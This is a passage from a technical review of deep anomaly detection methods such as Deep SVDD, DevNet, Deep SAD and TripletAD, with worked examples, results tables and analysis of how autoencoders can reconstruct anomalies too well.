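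*Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) raises a different objection, that the sphere may poorly describe where normal data lie. Minimising squared distance brings normal data close to the centre but does not spread them evenly through the sphere. Suppose the network outputs two numbers, and sound nuts range from −1 to 1 on the first but stay near 0 on the second. A defective nut at (0, 0.5) lies well away from every sound nut, yet its score, the squared distance from the centre at (0, 0), is 0.25, lower than the 0.81 of a sound nut at (0.9, 0). The best boundary here would be a thin strip, because most of the sphere contains no sound nuts and defects that fall there can be missed. The paper's method also maps normal data to a simple region, but aims for a distribution that the region's boundary describes well.

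### Digits and photographs

Ruff and colleagues tested Deep SVDD with the one-class protocol on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which gives ten tasks per dataset, and ran each task with ten random seeds. Each detector trained on about 6,000 digits or 5,000 photographs from one class, then ranked 10,000 test images from all ten classes. The Deep SVDD networks were small by current standards, with two convolutional layers for digits and three for photographs, and represented each image with 32 or 128 numbers.

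They compared it with a convolutional autoencoder, AnoGAN and three classical detectors: kernel SVDD, kernel density estimation and an isolation forest. Kernel density estimation places a small bump of probability around every training image and flags images where the resulting density is low. An isolation forest splits the data at random and flags inputs that take few splits to isolate. For the classical detectors, they first compressed the pixels with principal component analysis, keeping at least 95% of the variance. Averaging their results over the ten tasks gives these AUC-ROC scores.

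| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One-Class Deep SVDD | 94.8% | 64.8% |
| Soft-boundary Deep SVDD | 93.5% | 63.3% |
| Isolation forest | 92.3% | 55.5% |
| Kernel SVDD | 91.3% | 64.8% |
| AnoGAN | 91.3% | 61.8% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 89.7% | 59.4% |
| Kernel density estimation | 86.9% | 64.9% |

One-Class Deep SVDD beat the autoencoder on all ten MNIST digits and on nine of the ten photograph classes, losing only on ships, by 75.9% to 76.8%. The difference was sometimes large, as when the digit 5 was the normal class and it scored 88.5% against 78.2%. It also had the best result of all the detectors on eight digits and tied with kernel SVDD on a ninth.

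The CIFAR-10 results support the method much less strongly. Kernel SVDD and kernel density estimation, working on compressed pixels, matched Deep SVDD on average and beat every deep method on deer, frogs and trucks. Ruff and colleagues explain that most truck photographs have a street below and sky above, and deer and frog pictures have similar colours throughout, so comparing whole images works well and a network that looks for local features has little advantage. On birds, One-Class Deep SVDD scored 50.8%, about the same as guessing.

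The autoencoder was also a weak baseline on these photographs, averaging 59.4%, 5.5 points behind kernel density estimation. It trailed Deep SVDD most on frogs, scoring 51.2% against 67.7%, and without frogs the average gap between the two would shrink from 5.4 points to 4.2. Yamaç and colleagues later reached 71.7% with reconstruction on the same tasks, with some help from known anomalies.

The One-Class version did slightly better than the soft-boundary version on both datasets, even though the soft-boundary scores came from the better of two runs with different values of ν. Ruff and colleagues suggest this is because the training data contained no anomalies. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the soft boundary helps with contaminated data, which is what it was designed for.

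### Twenty altered stop signs

In the 2018 paper, Ruff and colleagues also tested whether the detectors could recognise adversarial examples, images altered slightly to make a classifier get them wrong. They trained each detector on 780 photographs of German stop signs and tested it on 270 unaltered signs and 20 altered ones. Over ten seeds, One-Class Deep SVDD reached an AUC-ROC of 80.3% (standard deviation 2.8 points), the autoencoder 79.1% (3.0) and the soft-boundary version of Deep SVDD 77.8% (4.9). The best classical detector, the isolation forest, reached 73.8%. AnoGAN's generator failed to converge on so little data.

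The 1.2-point difference between One-Class Deep SVDD and the autoencoder is too small to rank them, since it is slightly less than the expected standard error of the difference between two averages of ten such runs. The test also has only 20 altered signs. Pairing each with the 270 unaltered ones gives 5,400 pairs, so 1.2 points of AUC-ROC correspond to 65 pairs. Moving one altered sign above 65 more unaltered ones in the ranking would account for the whole difference. The unaltered signs that Deep SVDD ranked as most anomalous were badly cropped and seen from odd angles. They count as false alarms in the test, but an operator might well want to see them.

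### The autoencoder inside Deep SVDD

Differences in training complicate the comparison with autoencoders. Ruff and colleagues trained the competing autoencoder from random weights for 350 passes through the data. They started Deep SVDD from the encoder weights of a trained autoencoder and trained it for another 250 passes. Deep SVDD's scores therefore came from a network that had first learned to compress normal images for reconstruction.

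Pretraining an autoencoder was standard practice for Deep SVDD. The example command in *deep svdd*, the code that Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues published for their experiments, turns on pretraining. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes training an autoencoder as the first step, needed to find the centre.

The pretraining weakens the argument that Deep SVDD avoids choosing a degree of compression. Ruff and colleagues set the number of encoder outputs by hand, to 32 for digits and 128 for photographs, and pretrained the encoder as part of an autoencoder with a bottleneck of the same size. Minimising the sphere then makes the representation of normal data more compact, but it starts from a degree of compression chosen as it would be for an ordinary autoencoder.

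With the same encoder layers, continuing to train on distance to a centre, as Deep SVDD does, gave a better ranking than the autoencoder's reconstruction error on every digit. The source of the improvement remains unclear. Changing the score from reconstruction error to distance could account for part of it even without the extra training, because the pretrained encoder already provides a representation in which to measure distances. Separating the effect of the score from that of the training would require scoring images by their distance to the centre before any Deep SVDD training, and also training Deep SVDD from random weights. The published results tables contain neither run.

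### Detecting targets in radar noise

Deep SVDD and its kernel predecessor are still in use, including on data very different from photographs. Pinsolle, Rouzoumka and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Data Description for Radar Target Detection*, applied both to radar, where a detector must find a target's echo among thermal noise and clutter, which is echoes from things such as forests and sea waves. The normal data are recordings without a target. Classical radar detectors estimate how the noise varies and test for a target against that estimate, which works poorly when clutter produces occasional extreme values. Pinsolle and colleagues chose Deep SVDD over autoencoders because it builds compactness into training, the same reason given in 2018.

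They trained the network on 5,000 simulated target-free samples, each a vector of 16 complex numbers. Training took 15 passes through the data and included no autoencoder pretraining, so the method can at least run without it. They set the threshold on held-out target-free samples, for a false alarm rate of 1%, instead of using the radius that SVDD learns. That procedure works equally well with the One-Class version, which has no radius, and avoids relying on the ν-property for new data.

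With ordinary Gaussian clutter, both SVDD detectors found more targets than a classical detector that estimates the noise from samples, especially when the signal was strong. With heavy-tailed clutter plus thermal noise, they did better than the best classical detector above a signal-to-noise ratio of about 11 decibels and worse below it. Operational radars typically work between 10 and 15 decibels, so the advantage covers most of the useful range. Deep SVDD also lost accuracy on targets that barely move towards or away from the radar, which are the hardest to separate from clutter. Pinsolle and colleagues used simulated data and did not test an autoencoder, so the results support Deep SVDD only against classical radar methods.

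## The case for learning the ranking or the score itself

A radar detector built on Deep SVDD learns to keep target-free echoes near a centre, which gives them low anomaly scores. Its training never compares these echoes with ones that contain a target, so it doesn't directly make the target echoes score higher. Some researchers therefore train on that comparison. They give the network known anomalies, or inputs they presume to be anomalies, and penalise it when these don't score higher than normal data.

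Both camps present their training as matched to anomaly detection, but they mean different things by it. Ruff and colleagues contrasted Deep SVDD with networks trained to compress or generate data. Deep SVDD is direct by that standard, because training minimises the same distance that is used as the anomaly score. Pang, Shen and van den Hengel (2019), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Deviation Networks*, call Deep SVDD indirect because it still learns a representation and then computes the score from it with a fixed formula. They propose a network that outputs the score itself.

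One-Class Deep SVDD's loss is the average score of the training data plus a small penalty on the weights, so it does train the scores. But the method does not rank normal data below anomalies, and it has no trainable weights between the representation and the score. Pang and colleagues' DevNet adds both, so a good result for DevNet does not by itself show which of the two helped. An earlier method, REPEN, added only the ranking.

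### REPEN: training a distance to rank

*Learning Representations of Ultrahigh-dimensional Data for Random Distance-based Outlier Detection* (Pang, Cao and colleagues, 2018) presents REPEN, a method for data with thousands or millions of features, most of them irrelevant to finding anomalies. REPEN learns a low-dimensional representation for an existing detector called Sp, which scores an input by its distance to the nearest member of a small random sample. In this representation, that distance ranks anomalies higher. REPEN can learn the representation without labels.

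1. REPEN draws 50 random samples of eight inputs each. An input's initial score is its distance to the nearest member of a sample, averaged over the 50 samples.
2. It computes the mean μ and standard deviation δ of these scores. Inputs that score at least μ + 1.732δ become presumed outliers, and the rest become presumed inliers.
3. It forms triplets, each with two presumed inliers (a reference point and a comparison) and one presumed outlier. Outliers with higher initial scores enter triplets more often.
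4. A network with a single layer maps each input to 20 numbers. Training penalises every triplet in which the outlier is not much farther from the reference point than the other inlier is.

The threshold in step 2 comes from Cantelli's inequality. For any distribution with a mean and a variance, at most 1/(1 + α²) of the values lie at or above μ + αδ, or 25% when α = 1.732. Pang, Cao and colleagues describe this as an upper bound on false positives. The bound limits how many inputs REPEN can mark, but not how many of the marked inputs are normal. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 4% of inputs would pass the threshold, and in a dataset with 2% anomalies at least half of those would be normal.

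The sampling in step 3 also favours typical inliers as reference points less than intended. REPEN weights each inlier by the sum of all the inliers' scores minus its own. With 1,000 inliers that score 2 on average, an inlier scoring 1 has a weight of 1,999 and one scoring 3 has a weight of 1,997, so the choice is almost uniform.

The loss for one triplet is

max{0, c + d⁺ − d⁻},

where d⁺ is the squared distance from the reference point to the inlier, d⁻ is the squared distance from the reference point to the outlier, and the margin c is 1,000. Suppose the representation has two numbers instead of 20, with the reference point at (10, 0) and the inlier at (12, 1), so d⁺ is 4 + 1 = 5. The table shows the loss for three positions of the outlier.

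| Outlier's position | d⁻ | Outlier farther away than the inlier? | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (11, 0) | 1 | No | 1,004 |
| (30, 10) | 500 | Yes | 505 |
| (40, 20) | 1,300 | Yes | 0 |

The second row is already in the right order, but its loss is still large because the gap is less than 1,000. The network can widen the gap without improving the ranking. Doubling all its weights doubles every position and quadruples every squared distance, so the second row becomes 1,000 + 20 − 2,000, which is negative, and its loss falls to zero. In the first row, doubling the weights raises the loss to 1,016. Once the representation has stretched far enough, the triplets that still contribute are mostly those with the wrong order or nearly equal distances. If the presumed outliers were real anomalies, the share of triplets in the right order would estimate AUC-ROC. The comparison also removes the incentive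 to collapse, since mapping every input to one point gives a loss of 1,000 on each triplet.

Pang, Cao and colleagues tested REPEN on eight datasets with between 1,555 and 16.6 million features. Sp's average AUC-ROC rose from 0.753 on the original features to 0.795 on the 20 features REPEN learned, with gains on seven of the eight datasets. The largest gain was on internet advertisements, from 0.712 to 0.853. The exception was a collection of spam web pages, where AUC-ROC fell from 0.878 to 0.871, but scoring took 6 seconds instead of 1,880.

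When they gave Sp the 20-number code of an autoencoder instead, its average fell to 0.684, below its result on the raw features. This is evidence against measuring distances in an autoencoder's code, but not against reconstruction error, which they did not test as a score. REPEN's advantage over two other methods of reducing the data's dimensions was not statistically significant, and each of those methods could process only five of the datasets.

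REPEN learns from outliers that Sp picks, so Sp has to be roughly right. On a set of newsgroup posts, Sp had an AUC-ROC of only 0.536, and REPEN reached only 0.582. Labelled anomalies help most when Sp is inaccurate. When 80 of them supplied half of the outliers in the triplets, REPEN's AUC-ROC rose to 0.771 on the posts and from 0.773 to 0.916 on malicious web addresses.

### DevNet: training the score

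DevNet needs some labelled anomalies from the start. Its network ends in a single number, φ(x), which is the anomaly score. To give that number a scale, DevNet draws 5,000 reference scores from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and takes their mean μᵣ and standard deviation σᵣ. It then measures how far an input's score deviates from the reference,

dev(x) = (φ(x) − μᵣ) / σᵣ,

and minimises the deviation loss

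L = (1 − y)·|dev(x)| + y·max(0, a − dev(x)),

where y is 1 for a labelled anomaly and 0 for any other training input, and the margin a is 5. Nobody has checked the unlabelled inputs, so DevNet treats them all as normal.

Suppose one draw of reference scores has mean 0.01 and standard deviation 0.99. A sound nut with φ(x) = 0.8 has a deviation of 0.79/0.99, or about 0.80, which is also its loss. A nut labelled defective by the inspector, with φ(x) = 2.5, has a deviation of 2.52 and a loss of 5 − 2.52 = 2.48. Training pushes the sound nut's score towards 0 and raises the defective nut's score until its deviation reaches 5, where its loss becomes zero.

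With 5,000 draws, the mean is almost always within 0.03 of 0 and the standard deviation within 0.03 of 1, so the loss is close to |φ(x)| for unlabelled inputs and max(0, 5 − φ(x)) for labelled anomalies. The 5 is large because it is measured in standard deviations of the normal distribution, which Pang and colleagues also use to interpret scores as probabilities.

DevNet's output is a deviation from a reference score rather than a distance between representations. The last layer multiplies each number in the representation by a weight, adds the results and adds a constant. Suppose the representation has two numbers, the weights are 1 and 0, and the constant is 0. An input at (6, 0) scores 6, while an input at (0, 6) scores 0, the same as a typical input at (0, 0). Squared distance to a centre at (0, 0) would give both of the first two inputs a score of 36. DevNet can therefore ignore differences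 unrelated to the known defects, such as an odd reflection, but it could also ignore a new kind of defect. Only tests on anomaly types absent from training can reveal whether it does.

### Thirty labelled anomalies on nine datasets

Pang and colleagues tested DevNet on nine datasets of 7,200 to 619,326 records, including card payments, network attacks and thyroid patients. Some of the anomalies were rare classes, such as bald people in a database of celebrities. The detectors trained on 80% of each dataset, with 30 labelled anomalies and unlabelled data adjusted to contain 2% anomalies. The results are averages over ten runs.

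Pang and colleagues compared DevNet with several detectors, including a version of Deep SVDD that they adapted to use the labels. They added a margin that pushes labelled anomalies away from the centre, but the detector still scored inputs by their distance to it. A prototypical network, a classifier designed for very few examples, compared each input with the average representation of each class. Isolation forest was the only detector in the comparison that used no labels.

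| Detector | AUC-ROC | AUC-PR |
|---|---|---|
| DevNet | 0.916 | 0.574 |
| DevNet's loss applied to the representation | 0.899 | 0.550 |
| Deep SVDD adapted to use labels | 0.888 | 0.473 |
| REPEN | 0.838 | 0.263 |
| Prototypical network | 0.750 | 0.270 |
| Isolation forest | 0.708 | 0.140 |

DevNet had the best AUC-PR on all nine datasets and the best AUC-ROC on eight. Its advantage over the adapted Deep SVDD came mostly from three datasets, where it led in AUC-PR by 0.40 on newsgroup posts, 0.21 on malicious web addresses and 0.15 on school fundraising projects. Its lead on the other six averaged 0.02, and on card fraud it scored 0.690 to Deep SVDD's 0.688. REPEN did poorly even on the two datasets with more than a million features, the kind it was designed for, with an AUC-PR of 0.103 on web addresses and 0.222 on newsgroup posts.

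The variant in the table's second row most directly tests the claim that training should optimise the score itself. Pang and colleagues removed the output layer and applied the deviation loss to the 20-dimensional representation, with a 20-dimensional reference vector. AUC-PR fell from 0.574 to 0.550, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.106), and the variant beat the full DevNet on three datasets. About three quarters of DevNet's lead over the adapted Deep SVDD therefore remains without a scalar output. Most of the improvement seems to come from the change of loss, and there is much weaker evidence that a network should output its own score.

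Adding depth did not improve DevNet. A version with three hidden layers instead of one averaged 0.520, and Pang and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the small number of labels. Labelled anomalies make up half of every training batch of 512, so each of the 30 appears about 8,500 times during training, and a larger network has more capacity to memorise them.

The same repetition probably explains why DevNet tolerates contamination. At 2% contamination, a batch contains about five unrecognised anomalies, which training pulls towards a score of 0, and 256 draws of labelled anomalies, which it pushes towards 5. At 20% contamination, the number of unrecognised anomalies rises to about 51. When Pang and colleagues raised contamination from 0% to 20%, the AUC-PR of every deep detector declined. Averaged over those levels, DevNet's AUC-PR was 28% higher than that of the adapted Deep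 SVDD and three times REPEN's. *Multi-Cue Anomaly Detection and Localization under Data Contamination* (2026) extends deviation learning for images to cases where the contamination level is unknown. It weights training images differently as learning proceeds and adds artificial anomalies to the few real ones.

For images, the choice of what to score also matters. In *Explainable Deep Few-shot Anomaly Detection with Deviation Networks*, Pang, Ding and colleagues (2021) had DevNet score each patch of an image and average only the highest scores. If an image of a scratched nut has 50 patches, of which three score 6, two score 1 and the rest score 0, the average over all patches is 0.4, while the average of the top five is 4. Training the overall average to reach 5 would raise the scores of undamaged metal, which also appears in images of undamaged nuts.

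### Deep SAD: keeping the distance and adding labels

Ruff and colleagues took the other route and kept distance to a centre as the score. Their method, Deep SAD, which Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, introduced, extends Deep SVDD to use labelled examples of both kinds. With n unlabelled inputs xᵢ and m labelled inputs x̃ⱼ, it minimises

(1/(n+m)) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (η/(n+m)) Σⱼ (‖φ(x̃ⱼ; W) − c‖²)^ỹⱼ + (λ/2) Σₗ ‖Wˡ‖².

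The label ỹⱼ is +1 for a known normal input and −1 for a known anomaly. The parameter η sets the weight of the labelled data and was 1 in most of the experiments. With no labelled data, the loss is the same as that of One-Class Deep SVDD.

The exponent is 1 for a known sound nut and −1 for a known defective one. A sound nut at a squared distance of 0.5 from the centre adds 0.5 to the sum, so training pulls it inwards. A defective nut adds 1/0.5 = 2 at the same distance but only 0.1 at a squared distance of 10, so training pushes it outwards strongly when it is close to the centre and weakly when it is far away. DevNet pushes a labelled anomaly equally hard until its deviation reaches 5, and then stops.

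Ruff and colleagues first tried two other losses. One subtracted the anomalies' squared distances. It had no lower limit, since the network could always push anomalies farther out, and training diverged. The other was a hinge loss, which stops pushing anomalies beyond a set margin, but it was hard to optimise and gave worse results. Pang and colleagues used a similar hinge-type margin in their adapted Deep SVDD, so their comparison probably understates how well a distance to a centre can work with labels.

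Deep SAD is also based on the argument that anomalies should not have to resemble one another. An ordinary classifier assumes that members of a class are similar, which holds for sound nuts but not for defective ones, because a nut can be scratched, bent or discoloured. Deep SAD concentrates normal data around the centre and lets known anomalies scatter in any direction. The aim is for the representations of normal data to have low entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, and for those of anomalies to have high entropy.

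### Learning scores without labels

If the factory has kept no defective nuts, training needs a substitute for the labels. *Enhancing Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Score-Guided Network* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses reconstruction error. It trains an autoencoder together with a small scoring network, which takes the autoencoder's code as input and outputs a score s. The training loss is the reconstruction error plus a weighted guidance term. If an input's reconstruction error is below a threshold ε, the guidance term is |s − μ₀|, where μ₀ is a target just above 0. Otherwise it is λₐ·max(0, a − s), where a is 6 and λₐ sets how strongly training pushes up the scores of suspected anomalies.

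This loss is almost the same as DevNet's, but with a high reconstruction error in place of the anomaly label. After training, the detector uses only s. Huang and colleagues expect the features the network learns from clear cases to also separate borderline ones.

The substitute labels are very noisy. Users set ε as a percentile of the reconstruction errors, for example the 70th. Only 0.17% of the credit card payments in one test dataset are fraudulent. With ε at the 70th percentile, training would push up the scores of 30% of the payments, and at most about one in 175 of those could be fraudulent. The method still reached an AUC-ROC of 0.964 on this dataset, against 0.903 for a plain autoencoder.

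Across the seven tabular datasets, average AUC-ROC rose from 0.658 for the plain autoencoder to 0.777, and average AUC-PR from 0.286 to 0.442. Most of the gain came from two datasets of network attacks in which anomalies made up 25% and 37% of the data. A plain autoencoder does badly there because it learns to reconstruct the attacks too. Huang and colleagues tuned settings separately for each dataset and selected models on validation data, so a factory with no labelled defects might gain less.

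An anomaly that the autoencoder reconstructs well starts with the wrong label, and training pulls its score towards 0. The scoring network can correct this mistake only if the anomaly's code resembles those of inputs with high errors. When Huang and colleagues dropped the scoring network and applied the guidance to the reconstruction error, results varied widely, because one part of the loss lowered the error of suspected anomalies while the other raised it.

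### What the 2026 successors changed

*TripletAD* (Wadhwa and Nath, 2026) returns to triplets and then trains a score on top of them. It is designed for embeddings, the vectors that pretrained networks compute from text, images or speech. Each training input, normal or anomalous, is the reference point of one triplet. The triplet also contains one input of the same kind and one of the other kind, so it always includes at least one labelled anomaly. If 1% of the data are anomalies, each anomaly appears in about a hundred triplets per pass through the data.

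The triplet loss, with a margin of 1, brings inputs of the same kind together and separates the two kinds. A final layer then turns the representation into a score between 0 and 1. Two further terms train that layer. The first rewards high scores for labelled anomalies and ignores normal inputs, in case some of those are unrecognised anomalies. The second is

max(0, 1 − (mean score of anomalies − mean score of normal inputs)),

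which rewards a correct ranking on average and not for each pair. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, the gap between the means can never exceed 1, so this term keeps pushing throughout training.

Wadhwa and Nath compared TripletAD with DevNet and Deep SAD. Their training sets contained no unrecognised anomalies, unlike those in DevNet's original test. The table gives average AUC-PR.

| Data | TripletAD | DevNet | Deep SAD |
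|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, 1.65% anomalies | 0.394 | 0.178 | 0.073 |
| Eight text and image datasets, 1% anomalies | 0.244 | 0.204 | 0.210 |
| The same eight, 2% anomalies | 0.346 | 0.333 | 0.326 |
| Four text datasets, 3–4% anomalies | 0.936 | 0.884 | 0.932 |
| MVTec AD, a quarter of the defects in training | 0.704 | 0.671 | 0.625 |

Neither DevNet nor Deep SAD is consistently better, which suggests that much of DevNet's original lead over scoring by distance to a centre came from the weaker loss in the adapted Deep SVDD. TripletAD's advantage is clearest when anomalies are rare. With about 5% anomalies in the text and image datasets, it scored 0.520 and Deep SAD scored 0.535. The test sets with 1% or 2% anomalies each contained only 9 to 29 anomalies, so individual results on them are unreliable. Across the 72 settings with rare or few anomalies in which all seven detectors ran, TripletAD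 had an average rank of 2.4, compared with 3.3 for DevNet and 4.7 for Deep SAD.

Wadhwa and Nath also tested the detectors on records of AI agents that had failed a task because of one planted error. A detector succeeded if it gave the faulty step the highest score. TripletAD did so in 68.8% of 363 records, Deep SAD in 65.3% and DevNet in 60.6%, while a random choice would be right 35.6% of the time.

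Removing the ranking term lowered TripletAD's average AUC-PR on six datasets from 0.693 to 0.665. Training with the triplet loss alone lowered it to 0.186, and Wadhwa and Nath conclude that the representation by itself is not a detector. But that version scored inputs with an untrained final layer. They did not try scoring the same representation by distance, such as distance to the nearest normal examples, so the experiment does not show how much the learned score adds to a well-trained distance.

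Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Semantic Enhancement for Weakly Supervised Anomaly Detection on Tabular Data*, kept DevNet's loss and its margin of 5 but dropped the random reference scores, so the loss applies directly to the network's output. They changed the scoring network's inputs to an autoencoder's code, the size and direction of its reconstruction error, and features from TabPFN, a network pretrained on a large number of synthetic classification tasks. They also applied the margin to the reconstruction error, which trains the autoencoder to reconstruct labelled anomalies badly. Because labels are few, they blended labelled anomalies with unlabelled records and set the target score in proportion, so a record that is 40% anomaly has a target score of 2.

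On 42 tabular datasets, with eight labelled anomalies and 2% contamination, their method had an average rank of 1.5 among eight detectors by AUC-PR. TabPFN on its own came second at 2.3. It takes the labelled records as input and classifies new ones without further training. CatBoost, a standard classifier based on decision trees, ranked 3.9 when trained with all unlabelled records treated as normal. DevNet ranked 5.2 and Deep SAD 5.5. By AUC-ROC, DevNet ranked 6.0 and Deep SAD 5.1. On tables of this kind, with very few labels, general-purpose classifiers thus outranked DevNet and Deep SAD, whose losses were designed for anomaly detection.

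## Whether autoencoders reconstruct anomalies too well

Any detector built on reconstruction error, including the score-guided network of Huang and colleagues, can miss anomalies that its autoencoder reconstructs well. Bouman and Heskes prove that the simplest autoencoders reconstruct some inputs perfectly, however far those inputs lie from the normal data, and experiments with larger networks have found the same problem in ordinary images. How much this matters depends on whether real anomalies fall where the error is low and whether a fix can raise the error there.

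### Perfect reconstruction far from the data

The proof starts with principal component analysis, which reconstructs each input as the nearest point in a flat subspace. Let V be a matrix whose d columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning that subspace. If x is an input written as a row of numbers and measured from the mean of the data, its code is xV and its reconstruction is xVVᵀ. Now choose any code c and construct the input a = cVᵀ. Because VᵀV is the identity matrix,

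aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a,

so a has a reconstruction error of zero. Nothing limits the size of c. Starting at the outer edge of the training data and moving outwards within the subspace takes a as far as we like from every training input, while its error stays at zero.

A linear autoencoder gives the same result. At its lowest loss, the encoder multiplies by VC and the decoder by C⁻¹Vᵀ, for some invertible matrix C. C cancels, which leaves xVVᵀ again. Bias terms only subtract the mean of the data and add it back.

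For example, two gauges on the same pipe should always agree, and in normal operation both read between 1 and 3. The normal points then lie on the line segment from (1, 1) to (3, 3). A linear autoencoder with a one-number code replaces both readings with their average.

| Gauge readings | Reconstruction | Squared error | Distance to the nearest normal point |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), normal | (2, 2) | 0 | 0 |
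| (2, 3), slight disagreement | (2.5, 2.5) | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| (100, 100), both far too high | (100, 100) | 0 | 137 |

A fault that sends both gauges to 100 gets the same score as normal operation. The autoencoder has learned that the gauges agree, but not the range in which they operate. (A linear network trained on distance to a centre has a matching blind spot, in the directions it ignores.)

Nonlinear autoencoders can fail in the same way. Most use ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and output 0 for negative ones. One ReLU unit is enough for the gauges: the encoder computes max(0, x₁ + x₂), and the decoder outputs half of that for each gauge. This network reconstructs every normal reading exactly, but it also reconstructs the anomaly (100, 100) exactly. It does better when both readings are negative. For example, it encodes (−5, −5) as 0 and reconstructs it as (0, 0), which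 gives a squared error of 50.

Larger ReLU networks can fit curved data because different units switch on and off as the input changes. Far enough from the data in any direction, no more units switch, so the network becomes linear and can keep reconstructing inputs along a straight line. Whether it does depends on how well the encoder and decoder still match. Bouman and Heskes trained a small ReLU network with a one-dimensional code on 100 points from a two-dimensional Gaussian. In one area well outside the data, the mean squared error was below 0.1, lower than in much of the area the normal data occupied. A network of sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, did not have this problem on the same kind of data, but deep sigmoid networks are hard to train.

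### The gap between clusters

Reconstruction error can also be low between groups of normal data. Suppose a factory makes two sizes of nut, and an autoencoder with a one-number code gives the small ones codes below 1 and the large ones codes above 2. The decoder is continuous, so its output changes gradually from one size to the other as the code rises from 1 to 2, passing through nuts that the factory doesn't make.

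Training might teach the network to pull these in-between nuts towards the nearer group. Decoding a code just above 1 and encoding the result would then give a slightly lower code, and doing the same just below 2 would give a slightly higher one. Since the change in the code goes from negative to positive, it must be zero at some code in between, and the autoencoder reproduces the nut decoded from that code exactly. Better training can shrink the low-error region around that nut but can't remove it if the network is continuous and its code is a single number.

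The region can be large in practice. Bouman and Heskes tested autoencoders on two clusters of points and found that ReLU networks reconstructed points in the gap well. Sigmoid networks had a band between the clusters where the error was lower than for many normal points. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, found low errors between eight clusters arranged in a plane.

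### Searching for badly scored digits

Bouman and Heskes also trained a convolutional autoencoder on the digits 4, 5 and 7 with a code of two numbers, small enough to search completely. They decoded a grid of codes into images, passed each image back through the autoencoder and measured its error. The code (−4.2, −5.2), away from the codes of the training digits, decoded to a shape that shares some features with those digits but is not recognisable as any of them. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error of any training digit was 8.47, so the detector would rank this shape as more normal than every digit it trained on. When they trained on only 0 and 1, they found a blend of the two with an error of 0.022, against a minimum of 1.61 for the training digits.

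These differences overstate the risk of missing real anomalies. The constructed images came out of the decoder, so the network could reproduce them far more easily than real handwriting, which loses most of its detail when compressed to two numbers. A real anomaly also has irregular strokes and would rarely score near 0.014. But the detector will still miss it if it scores lower than an unusual normal digit.

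The effect also varied with the choice of normal digits and the random seed. In some runs, the low-error region disappeared after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. One low-error region, at the edge of the 1s, contained 1s drawn at an unusual slant, which a user would want the detector to accept, so not every such region is a fault. Bouman and Heskes stress that without anomalies to test on, users can't tell whether their network will fail. They recommend running this kind of search on any trained autoencoder, using gradient-based optimisation when the code is too large for a grid.

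### Anomalies nobody searched for

Ordinary test data also contain anomalies with low errors. Yoon and colleagues trained autoencoders on nine of the ten MNIST digits and used the tenth as the anomaly. The average AUC-ROC was 0.677, but the AUC-ROC was only 0.131 when the missing digit was 1, so the detector usually ranked 1s as more normal than the digits it had trained on. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the network can assemble a missing digit from parts of the others, since a 4 laid over a 7 looks much like a 9.

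Autoencoders can also reconstruct simple anomalies too well. An autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 photographs had an AUC-ROC of 0.006 when the anomalies were plain grey images and 1.0 when they were random noise, which is hard to compress. Reconstruction error depends on an input's complexity as well as how unusual it is, so a detector trained on detailed photographs may rank a blank picture as the most normal one it has scored.

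In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) show examples of other digits that an autoencoder trained only on 0s reconstructed with lower error than at least 48% of the 0s in the test set. *Anomaly scores for generative models* (Šmídl, Bím and Pevný, 2019) points out that training doesn't guarantee a high error away from the data, and says that others got good results by luck, because their anomalies happened to avoid the low-error areas. That seems too harsh as a general verdict, given how many kinds of defect autoencoders find.

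### Does a small enough bottleneck solve the problem?

Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, prove that an appropriate code size prevents the "identical shortcut", in which an autoencoder reconstructs anomalies because it has learned to copy any input. In their tests, a plain autoencoder with the best code size did better than more complex methods of restricting the code.

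Code size matters a great deal. When Denouden and colleagues trained autoencoders only on images of the digit 2, AUC-ROC fell from 0.900 with a code of 4 numbers to 0.827 with 16 and 0.652 with 798, about the number of pixels in each image.

A network that can't copy every input can still reconstruct some anomalies. The linear autoencoder for the gauges has a one-number code and can't copy (2, 3), yet it copies (100, 100) perfectly. Bouman and Heskes chose a two-number code for the digits to rule out the identical shortcut, but they could still construct anomalies that the network reproduced well. A small code limits the range of inputs the network can reproduce, but some of those inputs may still be anomalies.

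The other difficulty, which Ruff and colleagues raised against autoencoders, is finding the right code size. In tests by Denouden and colleagues, the best code for plain reconstruction error had 2 numbers when the normal digit was 5, 4 numbers when it was 7, and 16 numbers when it was 4. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they picked the size from evaluation results. *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparison of detectors for medical images, found that adjusting the code size was the most effective way to control an autoencoder, and that existing approaches still depend on test results to set it. It suggests matching the information content of the code to that of the normal data, but nobody had yet developed a way to measure this.

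### Keeping too much and keeping too little

Yamaç and colleagues name two opposite failures. In join blindness, a network with too much capacity reproduces the whole flat space that contains the normal groups, like the plane in the valve example. In meet preference, a network with too little capacity keeps only what the groups share, so it raises false alarms.

They tested three small autoencoders on normal data near two lines, with anomalies elsewhere in the plane that contains both lines.

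| Autoencoder | What it learned | Mean error, normal | Mean error, anomalies | AUC-ROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, two-number code | The whole plane | 0.143 | 0.136 | 0.456 |
| ReLU, two-number code | Approximately the two lines | 0.244 | 1.624 | 1.000 |
| Linear, one-number code | A single compromise line | 1.386 | 1.435 | 0.422 |

The two linear networks performed about equally badly, one because it reconstructed everything and the other because it reconstructed nothing well. The lines in this test share only a point, so the test shows the loss of accuracy on normal data but not the preference for shared features.

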